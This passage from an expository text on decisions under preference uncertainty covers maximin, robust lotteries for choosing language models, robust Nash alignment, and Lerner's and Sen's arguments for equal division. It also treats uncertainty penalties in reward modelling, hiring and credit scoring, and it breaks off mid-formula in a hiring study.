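The difference is large for total welfare. Suppose 1,000 newcomers have each given three scores, like Ines, and their errors are independent. With separate 95% intervals, the worst case puts every newcomer about 23 points below their estimate. But errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so a 95% interval for the newcomers' average extends only about 0.7 points on each side. A rule that uses the separate intervals therefore optimizes for a worst total that will almost certainly never occur.

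Pessimistic maximin is less sensitive to links between people. For a fixed option, it depends only on each person's lowest plausible welfare, whether or not everyone could reach their lowest level together. Links between options matter more, because they determine whether randomizing helps. Ben's welfare ranges from 1 to 9 under both Standard and Reverse, but he does badly under one exactly when he does well under the other, so the coin toss in the previous section gave him an expected welfare of 5 in every plausible case. Ana's expected welfare is 7.5, so the coin toss guarantees everyone at least 5 in expectation, compared with 3 for Hedge. A system that kept separate ranges for Standard and Reverse would treat 1 from both as possible for Ben, so it would choose Hedge.

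This guarantee is only ex ante. To guarantee Ben's actual welfare, the system still has to choose Hedge.

### Linear programs and zero-sum games

With more people and options, computers can find the best lottery by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints that involve only weighted sums. Let *s*, *h* and *r* be the probabilities of Standard, Hedge and Reverse, and let *t* be the guarantee. The system maximizes *t* subject to

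- 8*s* + 6*h* + 7*r* ≥ *t* (Ana)
- 9*s* + 3*h* + *r* ≥ *t* (Ben, if usual)
- *s* + 3*h* + 9*r* ≥ *t* (Ben, if unusual)

where the probabilities are at least 0 and sum to 1. The solution is *s* = *r* = 0.5, with *t* = 5.

The same problem is a zero-sum game in which the system picks a lottery and an imaginary opponent picks the person and the description that make the result as low as possible. Suppose the opponent picks the usual Ben or the unusual Ben with equal probability. Standard and Reverse then give 5 on average and Hedge gives 3, so no lottery can guarantee more than 5. The coin toss guarantees 5, so it is optimal.

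### Robust lotteries over language models

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use this approach to choose among language models when groups of users disagree. Their data are votes between pairs of responses from different models. For each pair of models, they calculate a margin by subtracting losses from wins and dividing the result by the number of comparisons, so a model with a margin of 0.6 wins 80% of the time. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being used, chosen so that no rival beats the lottery more than half the time on average. The models do not have to fit on a single scale from worst to best.

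Maximal lotteries can be unstable. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer 1 to 3 while Spanish speakers prefer 3 to 1. Every margin is 0.6. If 55% of the votes come from English speakers, the maximal lottery always uses model 1. If the share is 45%, it uses models 1 and 3 about 48% of the time each and model 2 about 5% of the time.

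A robust lottery instead maximizes the worst win rate over a set of plausible group shares. If any mix of the two groups is plausible, the robust lottery in this example uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any rival. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because the rival could be the same lottery.

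In the general version, the set contains all group shares reachable by moving up to a fraction ρ of the weight from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the method gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects against every possible mix of groups. For small ρ, the worst case is the average margin minus ρ times the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, so the rule is equivalent to penalizing that gap. Khalaf and colleagues prove that a linear program can find the best lottery, and that the program's size is proportional to the number of models times the number of groups.

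They also show how to choose ρ from the amount of data. With *K* groups and *n* votes, setting ρ to √(*K*/*n*) + √(2 ln(2/*q*)/*n*), capped at 1, ensures the set contains the true shares with probability at least 1 − *q*. The lottery's margin against its strongest rival is then at least −4ρ. For 37,109 votes in four languages and *q* = 0.05, ρ is about 0.025, and the lottery wins at least 45% of the time against any rival. With only 100 votes, ρ would be 0.47 and the guarantee would be almost worthless.

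This result assumes that each group's preferences are known exactly and that only the group shares are uncertain. In practice, small groups' preferences are uncertain too. The data from LMArena, a public site where users vote on model responses, included 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts, an average of about 10 for each of the 253 possible pairs of models. The pair with the most disagreement between languages had only 5. The general definition allows a set that covers this uncertainty as well, but the linear program and the guarantee do not.

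Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on LMArena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its probability among four. As ρ increased, the win rate on held-out votes, which were not used to compute the lottery, rose in the worst-served language and fell modestly in the best-served one. The gap between win rates on the original and held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2, so the robust lottery also depended less on chance patterns in the data. A second dataset, with users grouped by ethnicity, showed a similar tradeoff.

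### Robust Nash alignment

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) put the credible set around the preferences themselves. They build on Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any competitor. This method uses the probability that people prefer one response to another directly, so it needs no reward function. In the robust version, an imaginary opponent chooses both the competitor and the preference probabilities from the credible set, and the model is trained to maximize its worst-case win rate. A further term keeps both the model and its competitor close to a reference model.

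The set is coupled because all the pairs of responses share one budget, ρ. Each change to a preference probability uses part of that budget, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Moving a 53% preference to an even split uses about 0.002, while moving a 75% preference there uses about 0.14. The opponent can therefore reverse slim majorities using little of the budget, but cannot push every pair to its worst value at once.

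This coupling makes the problem hard to solve exactly. Ahmed and colleagues replace it with an easier game in which the opponent may exceed the budget for a penalty. The game's four players are the model, its competitor, the opponent's choice of preferences, and the penalty. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, apart from a small adjustable error, the easier game's guarantee is never above the true one and is below it by at most ρ times the minimum penalty. Their algorithm approaches the solution of the easier game as the number of steps grows.

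The guarantee can be weak in practice. The proof requires a minimum price of at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the pull toward the reference model. Ahmed and colleagues use τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2 in an experiment, which makes the possible shortfall 1, the entire range of a win rate. A stronger assumption about the best price removes this gap. The proofs cover only prompts with a fixed list of possible responses, and Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

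Their first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. One preference in each prompt was close to even and the other two were strong. At ρ = 0.2, ordinary Nash learning ended about 0.032 below the best achievable worst-case value, compared with 0.0014 for the robust method. The robust method did better on all 60 prompts when the test and training budgets matched. But preparing for more uncertainty than existed made results worse, as a model trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning when the test budget was 0.05 or 0.10. Ahmed and colleagues say the strong preferences are beyond the budget's reach because reversing one would require 0.5 or more. By their own definition, however, the weakest requires only about 0.14, so the larger budgets put some of these preferences in doubt as well.

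The second experiment used 8,000 film-review prompts, each with eight possible continuations, and three artificial groups of annotators who preferred detailed, concise or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues varied the groups' shares and counted how often the robust model beat the ordinary one. In their main comparison, it won under at least 76.6% of the mixtures at every setting. Training with a larger budget reduced this figure, from 98.6% with the smallest budget to 93.4% with the largest for mixtures close to the original. These percentages don't measure the size of the robust model's advantage.

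In the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained small language models to summarize online posts, and three other language models judged the summaries on 1,000 prompts. In five of six comparisons, the judges preferred the robust model's summaries between 57.7% and 73.2% of the time, and the sixth was a statistical tie at 49.2%. The judges were not used in training, so this is some evidence that the method works for unfamiliar preferences. It is weaker evidence that the method works for poorly known people, because the judges were language models and Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how well any individual user fared.

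## Does not knowing who wants what favor treating people equally?

The rules described so far choose one option for everyone, but sometimes a system has to divide something, such as a budget or a care home's staff hours, among people whose interests it does not know. The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that this ignorance is a reason to give everyone the same amount. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called Lerner's proof "interesting and elegant", and economists have argued about it since.

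### Lerner's theorem

The general version comes from Sen's *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973). It makes four assumptions:

- The sum to be divided is fixed.
- Each person's welfare is a concave function of their share, so each extra dollar adds no more than the one before.
- Social welfare is a concave function of everyone's welfare. It never falls when someone's welfare rises, and it does not depend on who is who.
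- The planner knows which welfare functions exist in the group but not who has which, and every matching of functions to people is equally likely.

Under these assumptions, equal division maximizes expected social welfare.

The proof is short for two people. Suppose one of them has the welfare function U and the other has V. The planner gives the first person *y*₁ and the second *y*₂, which add up to *Y*. If social welfare is the total, it equals U(*y*₁) + V(*y*₂) under one matching and V(*y*₁) + U(*y*₂) under the other. With equal probabilities, the expected total is

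½[U(*y*₁) + U(*y*₂)] + ½[V(*y*₁) + V(*y*₂)].

The average of a concave function at two points is never higher than its value at the midpoint. The first term is therefore at most U(*Y*/2), the second is at most V(*Y*/2), and equal division achieves both.

Sen's version takes one more step to prove. Let F(*s*, *t*) be social welfare when the person with U gets *s* and the person with V gets *t*. F is concave because social welfare is an increasing concave function of the two people's utilities, and each utility is concave in that person's share. The expected value of F for unequal shares is ½F(*y*₁, *y*₂) + ½F(*y*₂, *y*₁), which by concavity is at most F(*Y*/2, *Y*/2). The result therefore holds for the sum of square roots and for maximin across people as well as for total welfare.

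Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, gives an example in which $100 is divided between two people. One gets a welfare of *x* from *x* dollars and the other gets √*x*. Equal division produces a total welfare of 50 + √50 = 57.07, whoever has which function. A split of $99.75 and $0.25 produces 100.25 if the larger share goes to the person with welfare *x*, but only 10.24 if it goes to the person with welfare √*x*. If the two cases are equally likely, the unequal split averages 55.24, so equal division is better on average.

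The proof treats each function separately, so their scales don't matter. If V were 1,000 times larger, equal division would still be best. This is why Meade could say that the result holds even though we cannot directly compare different people's satisfactions. The planner doesn't need to know how people's welfare compares, although adding it into a total still requires comparable units.

### Needs, incentives and pleasure machines

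Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, objected to what Lerner's argument implies once people's capacity for enjoyment is known. Suppose someone invented a way to measure that capacity and found a hundred Americans who were enormously more efficient "pleasure machines" than everyone else. Maximizing total welfare might then require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality was a more fundamental aim than maximizing welfare. The objection matters in practice for a system that learns about people, because each answer it collects from them weakens the case for equal shares.

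The assumption of a fixed sum is also questionable. Lerner recognized that dividing income equally could reduce the total available, so he accepted a compromise between equality and incentives. The problem matters less when a system divides something that already exists, such as next week's staff hours.

Welfare may not be concave when people need a minimum amount. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) studies people who get no welfare unless their share exceeds a subsistence need. If the planner knows these needs, can meet them all and must do so, expected welfare is highest when everyone gets what they need plus an equal part of the remainder. With 10 units and needs of 1 and 3, the remainder is 6, so the two people get 4 and 6.

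Without the requirement to meet every need, the same calculation can favor letting someone die. In one of Tesfatsion's examples, one unit is divided between a person who needs nothing and a person with a known need. If that need exceeds 0.24 of the unit, giving everything to the first person and letting the second die produces the highest expected total. Equal division can also be the worst choice. If two people each need half of what is available to survive, equal shares leave both with zero welfare, while giving everything to one person at least benefits that person. Tesfatsion restores the case for equal division under uncertain needs by treating a need as a poverty line, below which extra resources still help, and assuming that each person is equally likely to have high needs.

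### Does ignorance mean equal probabilities?

The fourth assumption has drawn the most criticism. Stewart quotes two economists, Little and Graaff, who rejected it in the 1950s. In Graaff's words, "From absolute ignorance we can derive nothing but absolute ignorance." If a planner has no idea which of two people has U, the planner has no evidence for setting the probability that it is the first person at 50% rather than 30%.

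Friedman had already suggested avoiding this problem by replacing equal ignorance with the assumption that, when incomes are unequal, they are statistically independent of people's capacity to enjoy them. If we sort people into classes with identical welfare functions, each class then has the same average income. Moving a dollar from a richer to a poorer member of a class raises total welfare, so incomes should be equal within each class, and therefore across society. This makes the argument rigorous, but it replaces a claim about the planner's beliefs with a factual claim that could be wrong if, for example, people who enjoy money more work harder to earn it.

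Sen's second theorem uses no probabilities. It assumes that anyone could have any of the functions and that welfare has a lower limit. It applies maximin to social welfare, choosing the division whose worst result across all possible matchings of people to functions is best. This differs from Rawls's principle, which concerns the worst-off person. Equal division gives the same social welfare under every matching. The results of an unequal division can vary, but their average is no higher than the result of equal division, so the worst of them cannot be higher either. In the $100 example, the worst case is 57.07 for equal division and 10.24 for the unequal split.

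This version is only as convincing as maximin, which ranks options by their worst case even when little is at stake there. In an extreme example from Stewart, maximin requires giving up a payoff of 10⁶⁰ in 99 of 100 possible states to gain less than 0.000001 in the remaining one.

### When every probability is possible

Stewart looks for a middle position between using one probability and using none. The planner considers every probability from 0 to 1 that a given person has a given function, so an option has a range of expected values. In the $100 example, the range for the unequal split runs from 10.24 to 100.25, while equal division always gives 57.07. Several rules for sets of probabilities can compare such ranges, but they give different results for the unequal split.

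| An option is acceptable if... | Equal division | $99.75 and $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| its lowest expected value is the highest available | Yes | No |
| it is best under at least one probability (E-admissibility) | Yes | Yes |
| no single alternative beats it under every probability (maximality) | Yes | Yes |
| its highest expected value is at least every alternative's lowest (interval dominance) | Yes | Yes |
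| it has the highest minimum among the E-admissible options | Yes | No |
| its highest expected value is the highest available | No | Yes |

Stewart proves that the first five rules always allow equal division under Sen's other assumptions. So Little and Graaff were wrong that nothing follows from complete ignorance. But three of those rules also allow a split in which one person gets 399 times as much as the other. With other welfare functions, they allow giving one person everything.

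Equal division is the only acceptable choice under the first and fifth rules if social welfare is strictly averse to inequality. Without that condition, other splits can tie with it, as when both people get a welfare of *x* from *x* dollars and every split has the same total. Under the other rules, even strict aversion to inequality does not rule out very unequal splits. When Stewart takes the square root of total welfare in the $100 example, the unequal split still has the highest possible value, about 10.0 compared with 7.6 for equal division.

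Stewart describes two reactions. An egalitarian may be glad that equal division remains acceptable under such extreme ignorance. Someone who finds the $99.75 split plainly unfair may conclude that choosing under ignorance is not a fair procedure, or that a fair procedure can produce an unfair result.

If the planner starts with every probability from 0 to 1, the set always includes some so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely moves them. The statistician Larry Wasserman pointed out that the planner therefore stays just as ignorant after any amount of data. Stewart replies that this does not matter in a thought experiment where nobody learns anything. But a system that asks people questions needs their answers to narrow the set, so it has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

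### When the system knows one person better

All these results assume that the planner is equally ignorant about everyone. Sen's first theorem gives each person the same chance of having each function, and Stewart gives each person the same set of probabilities. In Tesfatsion's general version, any possible assignment of functions to people must be as likely as every rearrangement of it among the same people. A system that knows some people better than others violates this condition.

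Even a small departure from equal odds can change the best division a lot. In the $100 example, suppose the planner learns that the first person has a 52% chance, rather than 50%, of being the one whose welfare equals their income. The division with the highest expected total then gives that person about $84.50. The shift is large because one of the welfare functions is a straight line, so expected welfare has only weakly diminishing returns to income. The same information would have a smaller effect if both functions were strongly concave.

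Suppose a system has 10 units to divide between Ana and Ben, with good information about Ana but little about Ben. Ana's welfare from *x* units is √*x*. Ben's is either √*x* or 2√*x*, with equal probability. Three reasonable aims lead to three different divisions.

**Highest expected total.** Ben's expected welfare from *b* units is 1.5√*b*, so the system maximizes √*a* + 1.5√*b*, where *a* is Ana's share. If they had equal shares, another unit would add 1.5 times as much to Ben's expected welfare as to Ana's. The system therefore moves units to Ben until diminishing returns make another unit add the same expected welfare for either person, which happens when √*b* = 1.5√*a*. Ben gets 6.92 units and Ana gets 3.08.

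**Equal expected welfare.** The system now sets √*a* = 1.5√*b*. Since Ben is expected to get more welfare from each unit, he needs fewer units to reach the same level. He gets 3.08 and Ana gets 6.92, which gives each an expected welfare of 2.63. Ben's actual welfare will be either 1.75 or 3.51.

Pessimistic maximin chooses the division with the best worst case. Whatever Ben's share, his lowest plausible welfare is √*b*, the same function as Ana's, so the rule gives them 5 units each and guarantees each a welfare of at least 2.24. If Ben turns out to have the higher function, his welfare is 4.47.

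The first two divisions depend only on Ben's average. The third depends only on the bottom of his range, which happens to match Ana, so it gives equal shares. The table shows Ben's share for different ranges. It also includes the division with the highest worst-case total, which was 5 each in the original example.

| Ben's welfare (equal chances) | Highest expected total | Equal expected welfare | Pessimistic maximin | Highest worst-case total |
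|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* or 2√*x* | 6.92 | 3.08 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5√*x* or 2.5√*x* | 6.92 | 3.08 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5√*x* or 1.5√*x* | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

In the second row, Ben has the same average as before but a wider range, which moves the two cautious rules in opposite directions. Pessimistic maximin gives Ben 8 units, because he might need four times as much as Ana to reach the same welfare. The rule that protects the total gives him only 2, because he might gain little from them. In the third row, Ben's average matches Ana's, so the two rules based on expected welfare divide the units equally, however uncertain Ben's welfare is.

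Sen's theorem gives the same answer for every concave measure of social welfare, but that agreement also disappears when ignorance is unequal. In the third row, Ben gets 4.88 units if the system maximizes the expected sum of square roots of welfare, 5 if it maximizes the expected sum of logarithms, and 5.48 if it minimizes the expected sum of 1/welfare. If Ben gets little from each unit, he is probably worse off than Ana and has a stronger claim to help, but each unit also helps him less. These two effects exactly cancel with logarithms, so the first outweighs the second only when the system gives more priority to people with low welfare than logarithms do.

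Other economists have tried to extend Lerner's result to unequal probabilities. Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, finds a trade-off between how fully a planner can measure and compare people's welfare and how much the planner must know about who has which welfare function. Comparability matters in Ana and Ben's case because the scale of Ben's welfare function now affects his share, which it did not under equal ignorance. A system that infers this scale from how consistently people choose might estimate Ben's welfare as 2√*x* instead of √*x* just because he answers carefully. If it then maximized total welfare, it would give him 8 units instead of 5.

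## Whom does a penalty for uncertainty help, and whom does it harm?

When Ben's range of possible welfare widened in the last example, pessimistic maximin gave him more and the rule protecting the worst-case total gave him less. A simpler cautious method, the uncertainty penalty, subtracts an amount from each person's estimated benefit in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. It can also either help or harm people whose interests are poorly estimated, depending on how the system uses the reduced estimates.

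### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty is a quick way to calculate a worst case over a credible set. With one unknown, the lowest value in an interval is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The lower end of Ines's interval for music, 47, is her average of 70 minus 1.96 × 11.5.

The same result holds with several unknowns. Suppose a vector θ lists how much a person values each feature of an evening, and a vector *x* lists how much of each feature an option has. The person's welfare from the option is *x*ᵀθ, the sum of each amount times its value. The system has an estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each error and how the errors move together. A natural credible set is the ellipsoid of all θ for which

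(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ κ²

where κ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The lowest welfare in the set is

*x*ᵀθ̂ − κ√(*x*ᵀΣ*x*).

This follows from writing θ as θ̂ + Σ^½*z*, where *z* is any vector of length at most κ. Welfare is then *x*ᵀθ̂ + (Σ^½*x*)ᵀ*z*. It is lowest when *z* has length κ and points opposite to Σ^½*x*, which subtracts κ times the length of Σ^½*x*. That length is √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*), the standard deviation of the option's estimated welfare.

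For example, suppose we estimate that Ines values music and company at 5 each, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 2. A concert in the lounge offers both, so its estimated welfare is 10, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) = 2.83. With κ = 1, the worst case is 7.17, where both values are about 3.6. Separate intervals would let both values fall to 3 at once, for a worst case of 6. The ellipsoid couples the two values, so it is less pessimistic than a box of the same width.

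If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% set requires κ = 1.96 for one unknown, 2.45 for two and 4.28 for ten. The multiplier grows because the ellipsoid has to contain all the true values at once. With this larger multiplier, the penalized scores are lower bounds for every option simultaneously, with at least 95% probability.

### The penalty for Ana and Ben

Under Standard, Ben's welfare averages 7.4, with a standard deviation of (9 − 1) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 3.2. The standard deviation is the same under Reverse and zero under Hedge, which gives Ben 3 either way. The system has exact figures for Ana's welfare, so only Ben's estimates change.

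| Option | Penalized total | Lower of the two people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.4 − 3.2κ | 7.4 − 3.2κ |
| Hedge | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Reverse | 9.6 − 3.2κ | 2.6 − 3.2κ |

Hedge beats Standard on total welfare only when κ is above 6.4/3.2 = 2, and on maximin across people only when κ is above 4.4/3.2 = 1.375. Reverse never wins, because it has the same penalty as Standard and a lower score before the penalty.

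At κ = 2, Ben's penalized score under Standard is 1, his worst possible outcome. A system that maximizes the total therefore chooses Hedge only if it scores Ben's prospects below that outcome. Maximin switches to Hedge when his score reaches 3, well within his range of outcomes.

The penalty changes gradually with the probability of each description, whereas a worst case over a list of descriptions can change suddenly when one drops out of the list. The choice itself still switches at a threshold. With κ = 1.96, maximin chooses Hedge when the probability that Ben is unusual is above about 12%. Below that, his average under Standard is high enough, and his standard deviation small enough, that maximin chooses Standard.

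### Why the objective matters

Suppose the care home has one concert ticket and gives it to whoever would gain most. Ana's estimated gain is 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ben's is 7, with a standard deviation of 3. Under the best-estimate rule, Ben gets the ticket. With κ = 1, the scores become 5.5 for Ana and 4 for Ben, so Ana gets it, as she would with any κ above 0.4.

Suppose the home has one extra staff visit, worth 2 points to anyone, and gives it to the resident with the lowest welfare. Ana's current welfare is estimated at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ben's at 6, with a standard deviation of 3. Without a penalty, Ana gets the visit. With κ = 1, the scores are 4.5 and 3, so Ben gets it. The choice again switches at κ = 0.4, but here the penalty moves help toward the person whose welfare is poorly known. Ben may not need the visit more than Ana does, since a low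 score can reflect ignorance rather than low welfare.

A system that raises the lowest score can still withhold help from Ben if it is unsure the help works. Suppose the visit would add 2 points to his welfare on average, with a standard deviation of 3, independent of the uncertainty about his current welfare. The standard deviation of his welfare after the visit is √(9 + 9) = 4.24. For κ above about 1.6, the increase in the penalty outweighs the expected gain, so the visit appears to leave Ben worse off, and the penalty rules out the kind of help the system has least experience giving him.

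When a rule adds up people's welfare, subtracting the same penalty from every option does not change their ranking. Suppose a film gives Ana 4 and Ben 8, while a concert gives them 6 and 7. The concert has the higher total, 13 compared with 12. If the system is unsure of Ben's general level of welfare and subtracts 4 from both his estimates, the concert still wins, with 9 compared with 8.

The equal penalty does change the choice under maximin across people. Before the penalty, the lowest scores are 4 for the film and 6 for the concert, so the concert wins. After the penalty, the lowest scores are 4 and 3, so the film wins. Ben now appears to be the worst-off person at the concert, and his preference for the film decides the outcome.

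### Pessimistic rewards for language models

Developers of language models have mainly used uncertainty penalties to prevent overoptimization, in which training finds responses with high estimated rewards but lower true ones. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favors those with large positive errors. If ten responses all have a true reward of 5 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will average about 8.1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it will average about 5.8. When a prompt has both well and poorly estimated responses, the one with the highest estimate will usually be poorly estimated.

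*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the rewards from an ensemble, a group of trained reward models. Mean optimization uses the average reward. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest, which prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance across the models.

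Suppose five reward models score a novel response 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and all five score a familiar response 4.5. The true reward of the novel response is 4.

| Method | Novel response | Familiar response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.5 | Novel |
| Worst case | 4.0 | 4.5 | Familiar |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | 4.5 | Familiar |

This penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so its effect depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the averages but quadruples the variances, so the developer would have to halve λ to keep the same choices.

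By 2024, several groups had used ensembles this way. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that training several reward models takes extra memory and computation, even with a more efficient form of fine-tuning. It looks for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to any reward model they have already trained. The robust Nash method described earlier applies pessimism to preference probabilities instead of rewards.

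Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble can protect against overoptimization without protecting poorly known users. If all the models learn from the same pooled choices, their disagreement measures uncertainty about the shared reward, not about any particular user. For example, every model trained on the care home's anonymous choices could learn the same even split between music and film. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the choices do not show what any individual resident wants.

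The penalty could also harm people with rare tastes. A response that suits a small group will often have few ratings, so the models are more likely to disagree about it. Subtracting the disagreement pushes training toward familiar responses. The same problem arose in the concert ticket example, where residents were competing rather than responses.

A penalty helps partly because it does roughly what shrinkage does. Shrinkage lowers Ines's raw average of 70 to 58.6, and a penalty of one standard deviation lowers it to almost the same number, 58.5. But for a newcomer whose three scores average 30, shrinkage raises the estimate to 41.4, while the penalty lowers it to 18.5. Shrinkage can correct errors in both directions, but a penalty always lowers the estimate, which makes sense when the raw estimate is too high. That is a suitable assumption for the winner of a contest among many noisy estimates,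 but not for a typical poorly known person.

### Cautious employers and noisy tests

Economists studied penalties of this kind in hiring long before anyone applied them to language models. In their work, the uncertain quantity is a worker's productivity or a borrower's risk of default, not the person's own interests. But the decision still affects the applicant's welfare, and an employer or lender usually gives the job or loan to whoever looks best.

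*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) models an employer who sees a test score equal to true skill plus random error. The test's reliability, γ, is the variance of skill divided by the variance of test scores. The employer's best prediction of skill is γ × (test score) + (1 − γ) × (group average), which is the shrinkage formula again.

Suppose skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each of two groups. The test error has a standard deviation of 5 for the well-known group and 10 for the poorly known group, so the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. For a score of 70, predicted skill is 66 in the well-known group and 60 in the poorly known group. For a score of 30, the predictions are 34 and 40. If employers pay everyone their predicted skill, both groups earn 50 on average. Aigner and Cain define group discrimination as average pay out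 of proportion to average productivity, so they do not count this case.

The result changes if employers dislike risk. Under the utility function that Aigner and Cain use, an employer ranks workers by predicted skill minus *k* times the variance of actual skill around that prediction. This variance equals the overall variance of skill times (1 − γ), whatever the worker's score. In the example it is 20 for the well-known group and 50 for the poorly known group, so with *k* = 0.1 their average pay falls to 48 and 45, although both groups have the same average skill. *Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets*, a laboratory study, calls this second-moment discrimination, because the employer responds to a difference in variance rather than in averages.

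Aigner and Cain doubt that caution explains much of the pay gap between Black and white workers, which they put at perhaps 10–30% for workers with the same amount of schooling. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few mistakes, less cautious employers can bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large penalty would make it profitable to develop better tests. The model also predicts that the poorly known group earns more than the other group at low test scores (below 40 in the example above), but Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing this.

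Noise can hurt a group even without a penalty if employers hire only people whose predicted skill is above a cutoff. In the example, 16% of each group have a true skill above 60. With a cutoff of 60, an employer hires 13% of the well-known group but only 8% of the poorly known group, because shrinkage pulls the poorly known group's predictions closer to 50. With a cutoff of 40, the employer hires a larger share of the poorly known group.

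| Cutoff | Penalty | Hired, well-known group | Hired, poorly known group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 13% | 8% |
| 60 | 0.1 × variance | 9% | 2% |
| 40 | None | 87% | 92% |
| 40 | 0.1 × variance | 81% | 76% |

So being poorly known hurts a group when the cutoff is above the group's average and helps it when the cutoff is below. The penalty reduces hiring from both groups at either cutoff, but it reduces hiring from the poorly known group more. At the lower cutoff, this turns that group's advantage into a disadvantage.

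### Noisy credit scores

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the effect of noise in the US mortgage market. They combined credit reports for 50 million anonymized consumers with property records, demographic data and information about lenders. Their main measure of accuracy was the probability that a credit score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. This probability was 7–9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

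The problem was mostly in the data. Training separate models for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, barely changed the accuracy gap. About half the gap came from differences in credit histories. By the measure above, scores were accurate 72% of the time for people with one or two credit accounts and 85% of the time for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were roughly twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. A history of default also made scores less accurate.

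Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender to find out how much the noise harmed applicants. The lender sees a credit score and one other signal, which stands for everything else the lender knows. It averages these two with the group average, weighting each by its precision, and approves applicants whose result is above a cutoff. The lender is risk-neutral, so the model contains no uncertainty penalty.

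They also needed to estimate how often applicants who only just qualified went on to default. For this they used the timing of bank inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before an inspection, and the extra loans go to people who would otherwise have narrowly been rejected.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit-score noise had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. When Blattner and Nelson gave both groups equally precise scores in their model, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. An approval rate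 of 35% puts the cutoff above the average minority applicant, and noise does harm in the hiring example when the cutoff is above the average.

If lenders had also been penalizing uncertainty, minority applicants who narrowly qualified should have defaulted less often than other applicants who narrowly qualified. Blattner and Nelson estimate that they defaulted more often, at 6.9% compared with 6.3%, so there is no sign of such a penalty, and the harm seems to come from the noise itself.

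The disadvantage can also sustain itself, because people refused loans have fewer chances to build the credit history that would make their scores more accurate. Other information can partly make up for inaccurate scores. When Blattner and Nelson left only credit scores in the model, the gap in mistaken rejections widened.

### Adding a bonus instead

A penalty can make this kind of exclusion permanent. Suppose the care home gives out its concert ticket every week, and Ben's enjoyment varies from one evening to the next with a standard deviation of 2. If he attended twice and his estimated gain stayed at 7, the standard deviation of that estimate would fall from 3 to 1.28. His penalized score would then be 5.7 and Ana's 5.5, so he would get the ticket. But with κ = 1, Ana gets the ticket every week, so Ben never attends and the system never collects the evidence that would change its decision.

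The best-estimate rule avoids this only when the poorly known person already has the higher estimate. If Ben's estimated gain were 5 instead of 7, Ana would always get the ticket, even without a penalty. An exploration bonus adds κ times the standard deviation instead of subtracting it. With κ = 1, Ben's score in this case is 8 and Ana's is 6.5, so he gets the ticket and the system learns from the result. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

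In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a bonus for uncertainty on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained their algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated interview decisions for 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019.

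Their ordinary algorithm ranked applicants by the predicted probability that an interview would lead to a hire. The other algorithm added

1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

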